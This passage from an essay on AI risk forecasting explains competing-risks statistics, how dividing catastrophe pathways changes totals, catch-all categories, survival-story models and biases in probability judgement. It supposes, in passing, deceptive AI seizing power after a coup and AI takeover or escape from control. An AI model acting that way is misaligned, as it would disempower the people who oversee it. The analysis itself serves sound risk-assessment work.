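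Crude and net probabilities have to be combined differently. The crude probabilities of competing pathways can be added, so two pathways at 31.6% each give the correct total of 63.2%. Net probabilities have to be combined as independent events, 1 − (1 − 0.393)², which also gives 63.2%. Adding them gives 78.7%, which is too high. Medical researchers often make a version of this mistake. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from leading clinical journals and found problems with competing risks in 35 of them. In 24 of those, the researchers used a standard survival curve that is only valid if the competing causes are independent.

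### What a record of first catastrophes cannot reveal

The 39.3% figure assumed that the two pathways have nothing else in common. No record of which catastrophe came first, and when, could test that assumption. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved this for causes of death. In its example, each animal in an experiment has a potential survival time for every cause, which is the age at which it would die if that were the only possible cause. The experimenter sees only the shortest of these times and its cause.

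Tsiatis showed that for any data, some model with independent survival times fits perfectly, and that models in which the times depend on each other can fit equally well. A good fit is therefore no evidence for independence. He noted that researchers often assumed independence and were reassured when their calculations matched the data.

His example shows how large the error can be. In it, the true probability that an animal survives both causes, the first up to age t₁ and the second up to age t₂, is

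exp(−0.1 × t₁ − 0.2 × t₂ − 0.02 × t₁ × t₂).

The last term makes the survival times depend on each other. If only the first cause existed, 37% of the animals would survive to age 10 (in arbitrary units). A researcher who had perfect data but assumed independence would calculate 14%.

The data do set limits. In the 50-year example, takeover comes first in 31.6% of futures, the slow loss comes first in 31.6%, and neither happens in 36.8%. Suppose that something now makes takeovers impossible. All three rows of this table are compatible with the same record of first catastrophes:

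| Futures that would have had a takeover | Slow loss | New total |
|---|---|---|
| All escape the slow loss | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| Face the same hazard as other futures | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| All suffer the slow loss instead | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Ending the risk of takeover could therefore halve the total or leave it unchanged. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, describe the same problem for a machine that can fail in two ways, and credit Peterson with the tightest possible limits of this kind.

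One commenter on the Alignment Forum post argues that preventing coups could make things worse if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and pre-empts it. Suppose that coups have a probability of 5% and AI takeovers 10%, and that a coup rules out an AI takeover. If an AI takeover followed every time a coup was prevented, the total probability of catastrophe would stay at 15%, but worse catastrophes would replace the milder ones. If an AI takeover never followed, the total would fall to 10%. Using the commenter's one-tenth weighting, preventing coups reduces the overall harm only if an AI takeover follows in fewer than one in ten of these cases.

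A reply argues that few of them would, because someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power. If the AI then hands power to its user rather than keeping it, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. But the commenters also discuss the opposite possibility, that misaligned AI systems might keep a human leader in place while that was useful. Davidson and colleagues likewise expect that a coup carried out with deceptive AI might succeed only until the AI seized power for itself. The two views differ on how the pathways depend on each other, and a list of which one each country had suffered first would be consistent with both views.

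The answer may also depend on how the catastrophe is prevented. Koller and colleagues give the example of ending deaths from lung cancer. A drug that cured it would not affect other diseases, but getting everyone to stop smoking would also reduce deaths from heart disease. The emergency shutdown system and the alignment techniques in the shared-cause example differ in the same way.

There are ways around Tsiatis's result, but they need data that forecasters can't get for AI catastrophes. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that, under certain conditions, researchers can recover the missing information if they also know other characteristics of each subject, such as a patient's age or dose. This requires many subjects who differ in those characteristics. A catastrophe that permanently disempowers humanity has only one subject, which can fail at most once. Even with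 records from thousands of similar civilisations, a forecaster would still face the problem Tsiatis identified.

Some statisticians reject the idea of potential survival times. *Understanding competing risks* reports the objections that nobody can observe these times and that they may not help answer researchers' questions. A forecaster who only wants the total probability of catastrophe doesn't need potential survival times, because the hazards in the world as it is are enough to calculate it. But a forecaster who wants to know how much the total would fall if one pathway were closed off has to account for the dependence between pathways.

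Tsiatis concluded that a realistic treatment needs a closer analysis of the biology, and quoted the statistician Chiang's question of whether people with heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia than people without it. Researchers could study similar questions about AI, such as whether companies whose models evade oversight also give a few executives exclusive access to them, or whether countries that hand more decisions to AI have more trouble shutting faulty systems down. Unlike catastrophes, these smaller failures can happen repeatedly and together, so researchers can measure how they depend on each other. Applying the results to catastrophes would still require assuming that large failures are connected in the same way as small ones.

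## How the list of pathways affects the calculated total

Dividing a pathway into narrower ones doesn't change the total probability of catastrophe, as long as the probabilities of the narrower pathways are consistent with that of the original. But it can change how many pathways an observation confirms.

The earlier illustrative example had two mutually exclusive pathways, sudden takeover at 6% and slow loss of influence at 4%. News of gradual progress lowered the total from 10% to 9.1%, given likelihoods of 0.3 under a takeover, 0.9 under the slow loss and 0.6 under no catastrophe. A second forecaster agrees with all of these numbers but splits the slow loss into separate pathways according to where it begins.

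| Pathway | Before | Likelihood of the news | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 6.0% | 0.3 | 3.0% |
| Slow loss that begins in the economy | 3.2% | 1.0 | 5.4% |
| Slow loss that begins in politics | 0.8% | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Total | 10.0% | 0.54 | 9.1% |

Two of the three pathways now become less likely, instead of one of two, but the total is the same. This has to happen. Every future with both a slow loss and gradual progress is one in which the loss began either in the economy or in politics, so

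P(slow loss and gradual) = 0.032 × 1.0 + 0.008 × 0.5 = 0.036,

which is also 0.04 × 0.9. Dividing by the probability of gradual progress, 0.594, gives 6.1% whether or not the forecaster makes the division. The argument works for any number of parts. It also works for pathways that overlap, because the total counts the futures in which at least one catastrophe occurs, and giving those futures new labels doesn't add or remove any.

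The second forecaster must choose likelihoods for the parts whose average, weighted by the parts' probabilities, equals the likelihood of the whole, as it does here: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the forecaster gave both parts a likelihood of 1.0, the total would be 9.7%, but only because the forecaster had changed their mind about the slow loss. Thinking about the details of a pathway is often a good reason to change one's mind, but dividing the pathway into parts is not in itself a reason.

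### Counting the pathways that became likelier

Someone who wants to show that the news is alarming could instead divide the takeover pathway into ten narrow versions at 0.1% each and one broad version at 5%. Suppose gradual progress has a likelihood of 0.9 under each narrow version and 0.18 under the broad one. Its likelihood under the takeover pathway as a whole is still 0.3. The news now makes eleven of the twelve pathways more likely, including the undivided slow loss, but the total still falls from 10% to 9.1%.

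Counting the pathways that evidence has made more likely is therefore almost useless for telling whether the total probability of catastrophe has risen. The exception is when the pathways are mutually exclusive and every one of them has become more likely, in which case the total has risen too.

Entries in lists of AI risks are rarely mutually exclusive. Jackson and colleagues note, for example, that many entries overlap in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of potential and observed risks. If a new result made most entries in such a catalogue more likely, we would learn something about how its compilers divided the subject, but not necessarily anything about the total probability of catastrophe.

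### Two mistakes that make the total depend on the list

The proof requires consistent probabilities, and forecasters can easily break this condition. One way is to treat the parts of a pathway as independent when they are exclusive. Suppose a pathway has a probability of 50%, and a forecaster divides it into two exclusive halves of 25%. Adding them gives 50% again. Combining them as independent events gives

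1 − (1 − 0.25)² = 43.75%.

With ten parts of 5% each, the total is 40.1%. As the number of parts grows, the total approaches 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. It has then fallen by more than ten percentage points, although the forecaster has learned nothing. It falls because the formula for independent events subtracts probability for futures in which several parts occur together, even though these parts cannot occur together.

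The mistake can also hide the effect of real evidence. Suppose the forecaster splits the pathway into two equal parts while recording news that raises its probability from 50% to 55%. The formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.275)², or 47.4%, so the reported total falls even though the risk rose. The error is minor for small probabilities. A 10% pathway becomes 9.75% when halved and stays above 9.5% however many equal parts it is split into.

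A pathway can have independent parts, such as two unconnected ways for an AI system to escape control. If the two parts are equally likely, each must have a probability of about 29.3%, rather than 25%, for the pathway to have a probability of 50%.

A forecaster can also push the total upwards by refusing to give any pathway less than some minimum. A floor of 2% may seem modest. If every pathway on the list is at the floor and the forecaster combines them as independent events, the total is

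1 − 0.98ⁿ

for n pathways, which comes to 18% for ten pathways and 64% for fifty. There is nothing wrong with 64% if somebody has found fifty separate dangers and has good reason to put each at 2%. The mistake is to keep the 2% while the pathways get narrower. "AI systems disable the power grid" can't be as likely as "AI systems disable the power grid in winter" unless they would only ever do so in winter. If the total is really 10%, and fifty exclusive pathways share it, they average 0.2% each, a tenth of the floor.

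The floor also keeps good news from lowering the total. If ten independent pathways are each at 2% and a new safeguard halves each probability, the total should fall from 18% to just under 10%. A forecaster who won't go below 2% on any pathway leaves the total at 18% but would still raise it after bad news, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

### Making room for catastrophes nobody has listed

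So far the list of pathways has been complete, so every catastrophe involved a takeover or a slow loss. Real lists omit some pathways. A catch-all is a case that covers every catastrophe not on the list.

Suppose the forecaster gives the catch-all 5% and lowers the probability of no catastrophe from 90% to 85%. Takeover stays at 6% and the slow loss at 4%, so the total starts at 15%. By the weighted-likelihood test, the news of gradual progress leaves the total unchanged if its average likelihood across all the catastrophes is 0.6, the same as for no catastrophe. Writing L for its likelihood given the catch-all,

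(0.06 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.05 × L) / 0.15 = 0.6,

which gives L = 0.72. **The total falls if the catch-all's likelihood is below 0.72 and rises if it is above.**

| Likelihood given the catch-all | Named pathways (were 10%) | Catch-all (was 5%) | Total (was 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9.3% | 2.6% | 11.9% |
| 0.72 | 9.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| 1.00 | 8.8% | 8.1% | 16.9% |

The threshold is above 0.6 because the catch-all has to offset the named pathways, whose average likelihood is 0.54. That is 0.06 too low, and the named pathways are together twice as probable as the catch-all, so the catch-all's likelihood has to be 0.12 above 0.6. A less probable catch-all would need an even higher likelihood, and one with a probability below 1.5% couldn't reverse the direction of the change, because its likelihood would have to exceed 1. A forecaster can therefore ignore the catch-all here if they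 are confident that the list is nearly complete, but not if they think it might be missing a third of the danger.

### How could anyone estimate that likelihood?

This is difficult because a forecaster has to say how probable gradual progress would be if a catastrophe they hadn't thought of were coming. Two posts on the Error Statistics blog, *G.A. Barnard* (2015) and *G.A. Barnard* (2014), reprint parts of an argument about this problem from a 1962 book. The statistician George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if every possibility is included, and that we can never list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Dennis Lindley answered that he could set aside a probability ε for hypotheses he hadn't considered, and treat the rest of his probabilities as conditional on the other 1 − ε. Barnard replied that ε "may be anything up to 1" and that the choice of letter,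 which mathematicians usually use for small quantities, had "an emotional significance".

Lindley's method partly works for the AI example. Setting the catch-all aside leaves 95% of the probability. Takeover and the slow loss make up 10.5% of the remainder before the news and 9.6% after it. This calculation needs no likelihood for the catch-all, but it assumes that no unlisted catastrophe will occur, so it doesn't give the total probability of catastrophe.

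*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which averages over different stances on consciousness to judge whether AI systems are conscious, has the same problem. It discusses reserving some probability for an "Unknown Theory X", but has no way to estimate that theory's probability or predictions. Readers who think the list includes few of the possible stances can look at the result for each stance and ignore the average. The paper also suggests that some of its stances are general enough to cover many theories nobody has thought of yet.

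A broad pathway such as "slow loss of influence" covers many routes that nobody has described, while "slow loss of influence through AI-managed pension funds" covers very few. Dividing pathways more finely doesn't change the total if the estimates are consistent, but a list of narrow pathways needs a larger catch-all than a list of broad ones because it leaves out more of these routes.

For the part that remains, a forecaster could assume that unlisted catastrophes resemble listed ones and give the catch-all their average likelihood of 0.54. The total would then fall from 15% to 13.7%. If the news were instead equally likely whether an unlisted catastrophe or no catastrophe was coming, the likelihood would be 0.6 and the total would fall to 14.1%. Neither assumption is safe, since some dangers are missing from the list because they are unlike the ones on it, but the total falls under both.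 To conclude that the total rises, the forecaster would need a reason to think that unlisted catastrophes are especially likely if progress is gradual. One possible reason is that slow progress could leave more time for something unexpected to go wrong.

*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) shows more systematically how much such guesses matter. It examines how confident physicists should be in a theory that predicts partners for the known particles. It compares imaginary physicists who differ only in how much probability they give to alternatives to the explanations under consideration, including explanations nobody has yet conceived, so any difference in their confidence in the theory comes from that judgement. AI forecasters could likewise publish a table of totals, with a row for each plausible combination of the catch-all's size and likelihood. In the example,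 the table would show that with a 5% catch-all the new total lies between 9.6% and 16.9%, whatever the catch-all's likelihood.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) also use a range in *New theory about old evidence*, describing the catch-all with a set of probability assignments rather than a single one. To add a new theory, they divide the old catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keep the ratios between the older theories' probabilities the same.

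This rule matters whenever someone thinks of a new way for AI to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the new pathway has a probability of 2%. If a forecaster takes that 2% out of the catch-all, the catch-all drops from 5% to 3% and the total stays at 15%. Adding it to the total instead gives 17%, and the total would keep rising with each new pathway. Sometimes the total should rise, because a plausible danger that everyone had missed is a sign that the catch-all was too small. But a forecaster who expected to keep making such discoveries should have started with a larger catch-all.

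The rule has a drawback in long investigations. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses a standard guarantee that enough data will bring the forecaster's predictions into line with the true hypothesis. The paper offers another version that keeps a form of this guarantee. However, a guarantee about endless data is of little use for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

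### Incomplete lists and lower bounds

Most published models have no catch-all for unlisted pathways. Jackson and colleagues report that AI risk modellers have to choose a narrow subset of scenarios from a vast range, with no objective criteria for when the subset is large enough. Even for cyberattacks, which experts have studied for decades, models cover only some of the scenarios. Coverage is harder to judge for loss of control, which has no historical precedents. Participants in the workshop behind their paper suggested that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk.

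Jackson and colleagues consider such lower bounds useful for finding the most important pathways and comparing safety measures, but less suitable for deciding whether a system is safe enough, which calls for an upper bound or a worst case. For example, a regulator who allows a risk of up to 1% cannot tell from a lower bound of 0.5% whether a system meets that limit.

However, a lower bound on the total can fall while the total itself rises. In the bottom row of the catch-all table, the named pathways fall from 10% to 8.8% while the total rises from 15% to 16.9%. Both 10% and 8.8% are correct lower bounds, but someone who tracked only the bound would think the risk had fallen. The estimate is also a lower bound only if the figures for the named pathways are sound. Adding overlapping pathways, or giving each a generous minimum, can push the sum above the true total even when the list is missing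 a great deal.

One way to miss fewer pathways is to build the list more systematically. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework that starts from a classification of AI systems' capabilities, knowledge, opportunities to act and areas of impact, instead of from scenarios people already discuss. This should add some pathways that nobody would otherwise have named, but it can't show that the list is complete.

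Adding detail to each scenario may not improve the estimate. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which can look more accurate than they are. Dividing a scenario more finely leaves the total unchanged only if the forecaster can estimate the finer probabilities consistently, which is harder when evidence is sparse.

### Dividing catastrophes by what comes before them

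Sienicki and Sienicki avoid some of these problems by dividing outcomes with a yes-or-no question. Their failure-mode analysis discusses misaligned AI, misuse, organisational failure and competition between developers, but doesn't add these pathways up, because they overlap and affect one another. It asks instead whether a permanent outcome comes with a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which gives two exclusive branches:

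P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without catastrophe),

where Q is the probability of avoiding every permanent outcome if the catastrophe occurs. No catch-all is necessary, since even a disaster nobody has imagined falls into one branch or the other. The price is that the formula says nothing about where the numbers come from, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't supply any.

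They warn against reading too much into Q. Suppose again that the probability of catastrophe is 10%, of which six percentage points are recoverable and four permanent. A further 5% probability of permanent outcomes without a catastrophe brings the total to 9%. Better emergency planning then removes four of the six recoverable points but only one of the four permanent ones. The total falls to 8%, even though Q also falls, from 60% to 40%, because the remaining catastrophes are harder to recover from.

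The mistake of assuming independence can reappear inside a branch. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a forecaster can't just multiply the chances of avoiding each of their three permanent outcomes. If each chance is 80%, multiplying gives a Q of 51%. The true value could be anywhere from 40%, if no catastrophe causes more than one outcome, to 80%, if the same catastrophes cause all three.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a longer series of questions: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, and whether it is well aligned and corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it. The paper counts a takeover as doom only if the AI lacks either of these last two properties. A takeover by an AI with both leads to an age of plenty, the best outcome the paper lists.

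News about a pathway called "AI takeover" can therefore mislead anyone who uses this division. If AI systems prove more trustworthy than expected and people hand them more power as a result, the probability of a takeover might rise from 20% to 30% while the share of takeovers that end badly falls from 50% to 30%. The probability of doom would then fall from 10% to 9%.

### Dividing the ways to survive

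Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the list around. They ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years, and describe four ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
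- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat the four as layers of protection, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail. Humanity is destroyed if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. As with Carlsmith's premises, the failures don't have to be independent. "Destroyed" here covers extinction, near-extinction and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices, but not the mere loss of political control.

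Cappelen and colleagues consider several imaginary forecasters. The four middle columns give the probability that each layer succeeds if the earlier layers have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
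| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist considers destruction 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does. The paper instead says that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but their probabilities of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three. The paper makes a similar error in its range for a forecaster who gives each layer between 5% and 25%, where the lower end should be about 32%, not 24%.

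The order of the layers affects the share of futures attributed to each one, but not the total. Suppose a scientific barrier and a ban are independent and each has a probability of 50%. If the barrier comes first, it accounts for 50% of futures and the ban for 25%. If the ban comes first, the figures swap. Either way, a plateau protects humanity in 75% of futures, which is why Cappelen and colleagues say it doesn't matter how we classify a future with both a barrier and a ban.

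### Evidence for one survival story

Suppose a result raises the moderate optimist's probability that the alignment layer succeeds from 50% to 60% and doesn't affect the other layers. The probability that the layer fails drops by a fifth, from 50% to 40%, so the probability of destruction also drops by a fifth, from 6.25% to 5%. For the pessimist, the same ten-point increase in one layer, from 10% to 20%, cuts that layer's probability of failure by only a ninth, so the probability of destruction also drops by a ninth, from 65.6% to 58.3%.

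But a survival story can also become more likely because an earlier layer has weakened. Suppose AI capabilities keep improving, and the moderate optimist lowers the probability of a technical plateau from 50% to 20% without changing the later layers. The table gives the overall probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 50% | 20% |
| Cultural plateau | 25% | 40% |
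| Alignment | 12.5% | 20% |
| Oversight | 6.25% | 10% |
| Humanity destroyed | 6.25% | 10% |

Three of the four survival stories have become more likely, but so has destruction. The fourth, a technical plateau, had contributed most to the probability of survival, and the probability it lost went to all the other outcomes in proportion to how likely they already were. Counting the survival stories that became more likely is therefore no more reliable a way to judge the total than counting pathways to catastrophe.

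Some evidence raises the probability that one layer will work and lowers it for another. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious AI accident could persuade governments to ban dangerous research, but the same accident might show that alignment is going badly. If it raises the moderate optimist's probability for cultural plateau from 50% to 60% and lowers the one for alignment from 50% to 40%, the probability of destruction falls from 6.25% to 6%. If it also lowers the probability for oversight from 50% to 40%, the probability of destruction rises to 7.2%.

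### Why an incomplete survival list errs the other way

The calculated total will be too low if the list omits a pathway to catastrophe and too high if it omits a way to survive. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding an option for "other survival stories". They mostly treat the odd scenarios they discuss, such as rival AI systems holding one another in check or humans merging with AI, as special cases of alignment or oversight. If another story had a 20% chance of saving humanity after all four layers failed, the moderate optimist's figure would fall from 6.25% to 5% and the pessimist's from 65.6% to 52.5%.

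Setting a minimum probability for each survival story lowers the calculated probability of destruction, whereas setting one for each catastrophe raises it. If every survival story gets at least 10%, the highest possible probability of destruction is 65.6% with four stories, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty.

This weakens Cappelen and colleagues' argument that relatively conservative estimates put the probability of destruction at 5% or more. Their example has four layers, each with a 50% chance of success, which gives 6.25%. But the same 50% gives a different total if the number of layers changes. Merging the two plateaus into one layer and keeping 50% for every layer would give 12.5%, and adding a fifth layer at 50% would give 3.1%.

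Their other argument for the 5% figure doesn't have this problem. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of protecting humanity, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. For the probability of destruction to stay below 5%, humanity must then have more than a 75% chance of surviving it, no matter how many ways of surviving are listed.

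## Experiments and surveys: how people's totals depend on the list of pathways

A forecaster with consistent probabilities gets the same total however finely they divide the pathways. Most people are less consistent, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how much people's answers depend on the list they are shown.

### A car that won't start

The classic experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a system's failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked participants to estimate what share of a car's failures to start belonged to each branch. The full version of the tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems".

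Other groups saw the tree with three of the named branches removed. Failures of those kinds now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have grown by the combined share of the three missing branches.

| Group and missing branches | "All other problems" in the full tree | What it should have been in the short tree | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, vandalism | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
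| Students: battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, vandalism | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students moved 16% of the probability of the removed branches to "all other problems" in the first case and 28% in the second. Garage mechanics moved 41%. Both groups gave the rest to the branches that were still listed. Students with the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of failures, and students with the first short tree blamed it for 43%, although they had learned nothing new about batteries.

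Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two branches. Adding detail to the tree without dividing its main branches made little difference.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined three possible explanations for why people neglect causes missing from a fault tree. People may find it hard to think of unlisted causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. That assumption can be sensible, since a list from a competent engineer is evidence about which causes matter. It is less justified with AI, because nobody has seen the failures the list is supposed to cover.

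*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

The participants knew that the car hadn't started, so the experiment shows how people divide a fixed 100% among causes. In an AI forecast, the probability of an omitted pathway can also end up under "no catastrophe". Suppose that a complete list would give a total of 15%, and that someone removes a pathway that contributes five percentage points. A forecaster who moved 41% of those points to the catch-all, as the mechanics did, and the rest to "no catastrophe" would report a total of about 12%.

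### Why the parts seem likelier than the whole

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

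P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Describing an event in more detail tends to increase its support, because the details bring more examples to mind or make them more vivid. In a later version of the theory, from 1997, Rottenstreich and Tversky added that people give even more support to the parts when they judge them one at a time. For an event A made up of two exclusive parts,

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

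Suppose, for illustration, that "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 10 and "no catastrophe" has 90, so people judge the total probability to be 10%. If describing the catastrophe as "a sudden takeover or a slow loss of influence" raises its support to 14, the total becomes 14/104, or 13.5%. If people then judge each pathway separately, and each has a support of 8 against 92 for its not happening, the two probabilities add up to 16%.

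Tversky and Koehler measured the effect with causes of death. People put the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. They put unnatural causes as a whole at 32%, but their estimates for the parts added up to 53%. The sum of the parts exceeded the estimate for the whole by about a quarter for natural causes and two thirds for unnatural causes.

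The effect also works in reverse, so describing the alternative in more detail lowers the judged probability of the event. In the illustrative example, someone who lists the ways humanity could avoid a catastrophe might raise the support for that outcome from 90 to 120, which lowers the judged total probability of catastrophe from 10% to 7.7%. Similarly, listing the ways a patient could survive makes survival seem more likely.

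A study of search and rescue found the effect among people with relevant experience. Researchers gave 32 men who had planned searches the same fictional case of a missing person. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it.

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, explain that people judging a single possibility treat its alternatives as one combined hypothesis, which makes the alternatives seem less well supported. If forecasters consider ten AI pathways one at a time, this effect raises each estimate, which is part of the reason the ten estimates can add up to a total that is far too high.

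Tversky and Koehler also found that when evidence fits several hypotheses at once, the sum of people's probabilities for the separate hypotheses exceeds their probability for the whole by a larger margin. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one of three suspects is guilty, considers them equally likely, and then learns that all three were in debt. If debt is equally likely whichever suspect is guilty, each probability should stay at 33%. But a detective who considers each suspect separately may find all three more suspicious and raise each to 45%, for a sum of 135%. News that AI systems have become more capable could have a similar effect on a long list of AI pathways.

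The excess is also smaller when people estimate frequencies. This suggests that a forecaster should ask how many of 1,000 futures contain a takeover before asking for the probability of one. Asking in this order would reduce the excess but not eliminate it.

### When a longer description lowers the estimate

As an exception to the unpacking effect, listing unlikely examples of an event makes the whole event seem less likely. In experiments by Hadjichristidis and colleagues (1999), students gave a higher probability to death from a natural cause than to the same event described through unlikely examples. An AI forecast that began with a few far-fetched pathways could therefore produce a lower total than one with no list.

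Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, challenge another part of support theory. The theory's formula implies that the probabilities people give to two exclusive possibilities that cover everything add up to 100%, but in the experiments some pairs added up to more and others to less. So even the probabilities someone gives for catastrophe and for no catastrophe may not add up to 100%.

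People also make a more basic mistake with "or". Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of its parts, which is impossible. Participants seemed to be averaging the likelihoods of A and B, and they weren't reading "A or B" as "A or B, but not both".

Forecasters who average the probabilities of exclusive pathways, instead of adding them, can lower their estimate of the total risk after discovering a new danger. Suppose a forecaster has two exclusive pathways at 10% and 2%. The total should be 12%, but the forecaster averages them and gets 6%. If the forecaster then discovers a third exclusive pathway with a probability of 1%, the total should rise to 13%, but the average falls to 4.3%.

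A survey of AI researchers may show a similar effect. In 2022 AI Impacts, a research group, asked some machine-learning researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely such an outcome was to result from humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Because different researchers answered the two questions, the gap doesn't show that any one of them was inconsistent, and it could be due to chance. But the apparent risk differs by a factor of two depending on which figure is quoted.

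### The pull towards equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about a set of possibilities may give each the same probability, which psychologists call an ignorance prior. That probability depends on how many possibilities the person has in mind, which the wording of a question can change. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich found that people gave the same event a higher probability when the question was worded the first way.

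This could simply mean that the second wording makes any event seem less likely. To check, Fox and Rottenstreich included a question about an event that covered five of the seven possibilities, so dividing probability equally among the possibilities would give a higher estimate under the second wording. The mean estimate was higher with the second wording, at 72% compared with 61%.

Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, registered their methods in advance and repeated four of the five original studies with 603 Americans. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average answers, measured in standard deviations.

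| Question | Original effect | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, one of seven days | 0.55 (average of three questions) | 0.25 |
| Sports | | 0.15 |
| Business | | 0.08 |
| Weather, five of seven | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Job applicant, with part of a reference letter | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Every effect was smaller than in the original, and the one for the business question was too small to distinguish from zero. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, though they acknowledge they hadn't decided in advance how to count a study in which only two of three questions showed the effect. The job applicant question is the most relevant to AI forecasts, because participants had some information to go on. The wording still affected their answers.

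The effect on decisions did not replicate. Participants chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $50 if IBM's share price rose more that day than any other in the Dow Jones index. In the original experiment, 23% took the gamble when the wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested many. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. A list can therefore change the probability someone states without changing what they do, at least for a small bet.

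Decision analysts often ask experts to divide 100% among a set of exclusive events, and the experts' answers are subject to the same bias. Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that these answers are systematically too close to equal. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that when people give ranges, their lower and upper limits also depend on the list, so asking for ranges doesn't solve the problem.

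### Separating the list from the belief

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a mixture of the person's support for an event and a prior belief that all the listed events are equally likely. A simple version for AI catastrophe is

stated total = (1 − w) × believed total + w × (catastrophes on the list / all cases on the list),

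where w is the weight on equal shares. The table applies this to a forecaster who believes that the total is 10% and gives equal shares a weight of 20%. Both numbers are illustrative.

| List | Stated total |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 18.0% |
| Takeover, slow loss, no catastrophe | 21.3% |
| Ten pathways to catastrophe, no catastrophe | 26.2% |
| Catastrophe, ten ways to avoid one | 9.8% |

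The forecaster's belief is the same in every row, but the stated total varies by a factor of more than two. Researchers could recover the belief by giving different lists to two randomly chosen groups. In this example, going from two pathways to ten raises the stated total by 4.8 points and the share of listed options that are catastrophes from 67% to 91%, which implies a weight of 20% on equal shares. Subtracting the equal-shares part from the stated total and dividing the rest by 80% gives the forecaster's belief of 10%. This works only if the weight is the same for both lists, which a third list could test.

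The model also shows what the bias does to a change in the total. If the list stays the same, the part due to equal shares cancels out. News that lowers the forecaster's belief from 10% to 9.1% lowers the stated total from 21.3% to 20.6%, which is in the right direction but a fifth too small. But suppose the researchers add two pathways to the list before asking again. The stated total is then 23.3%, so it has risen even though the forecaster has become less worried. **A change between two surveys is therefore much easier to interpret if both used the same list.**

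### How AI researchers divided the risk in 2020

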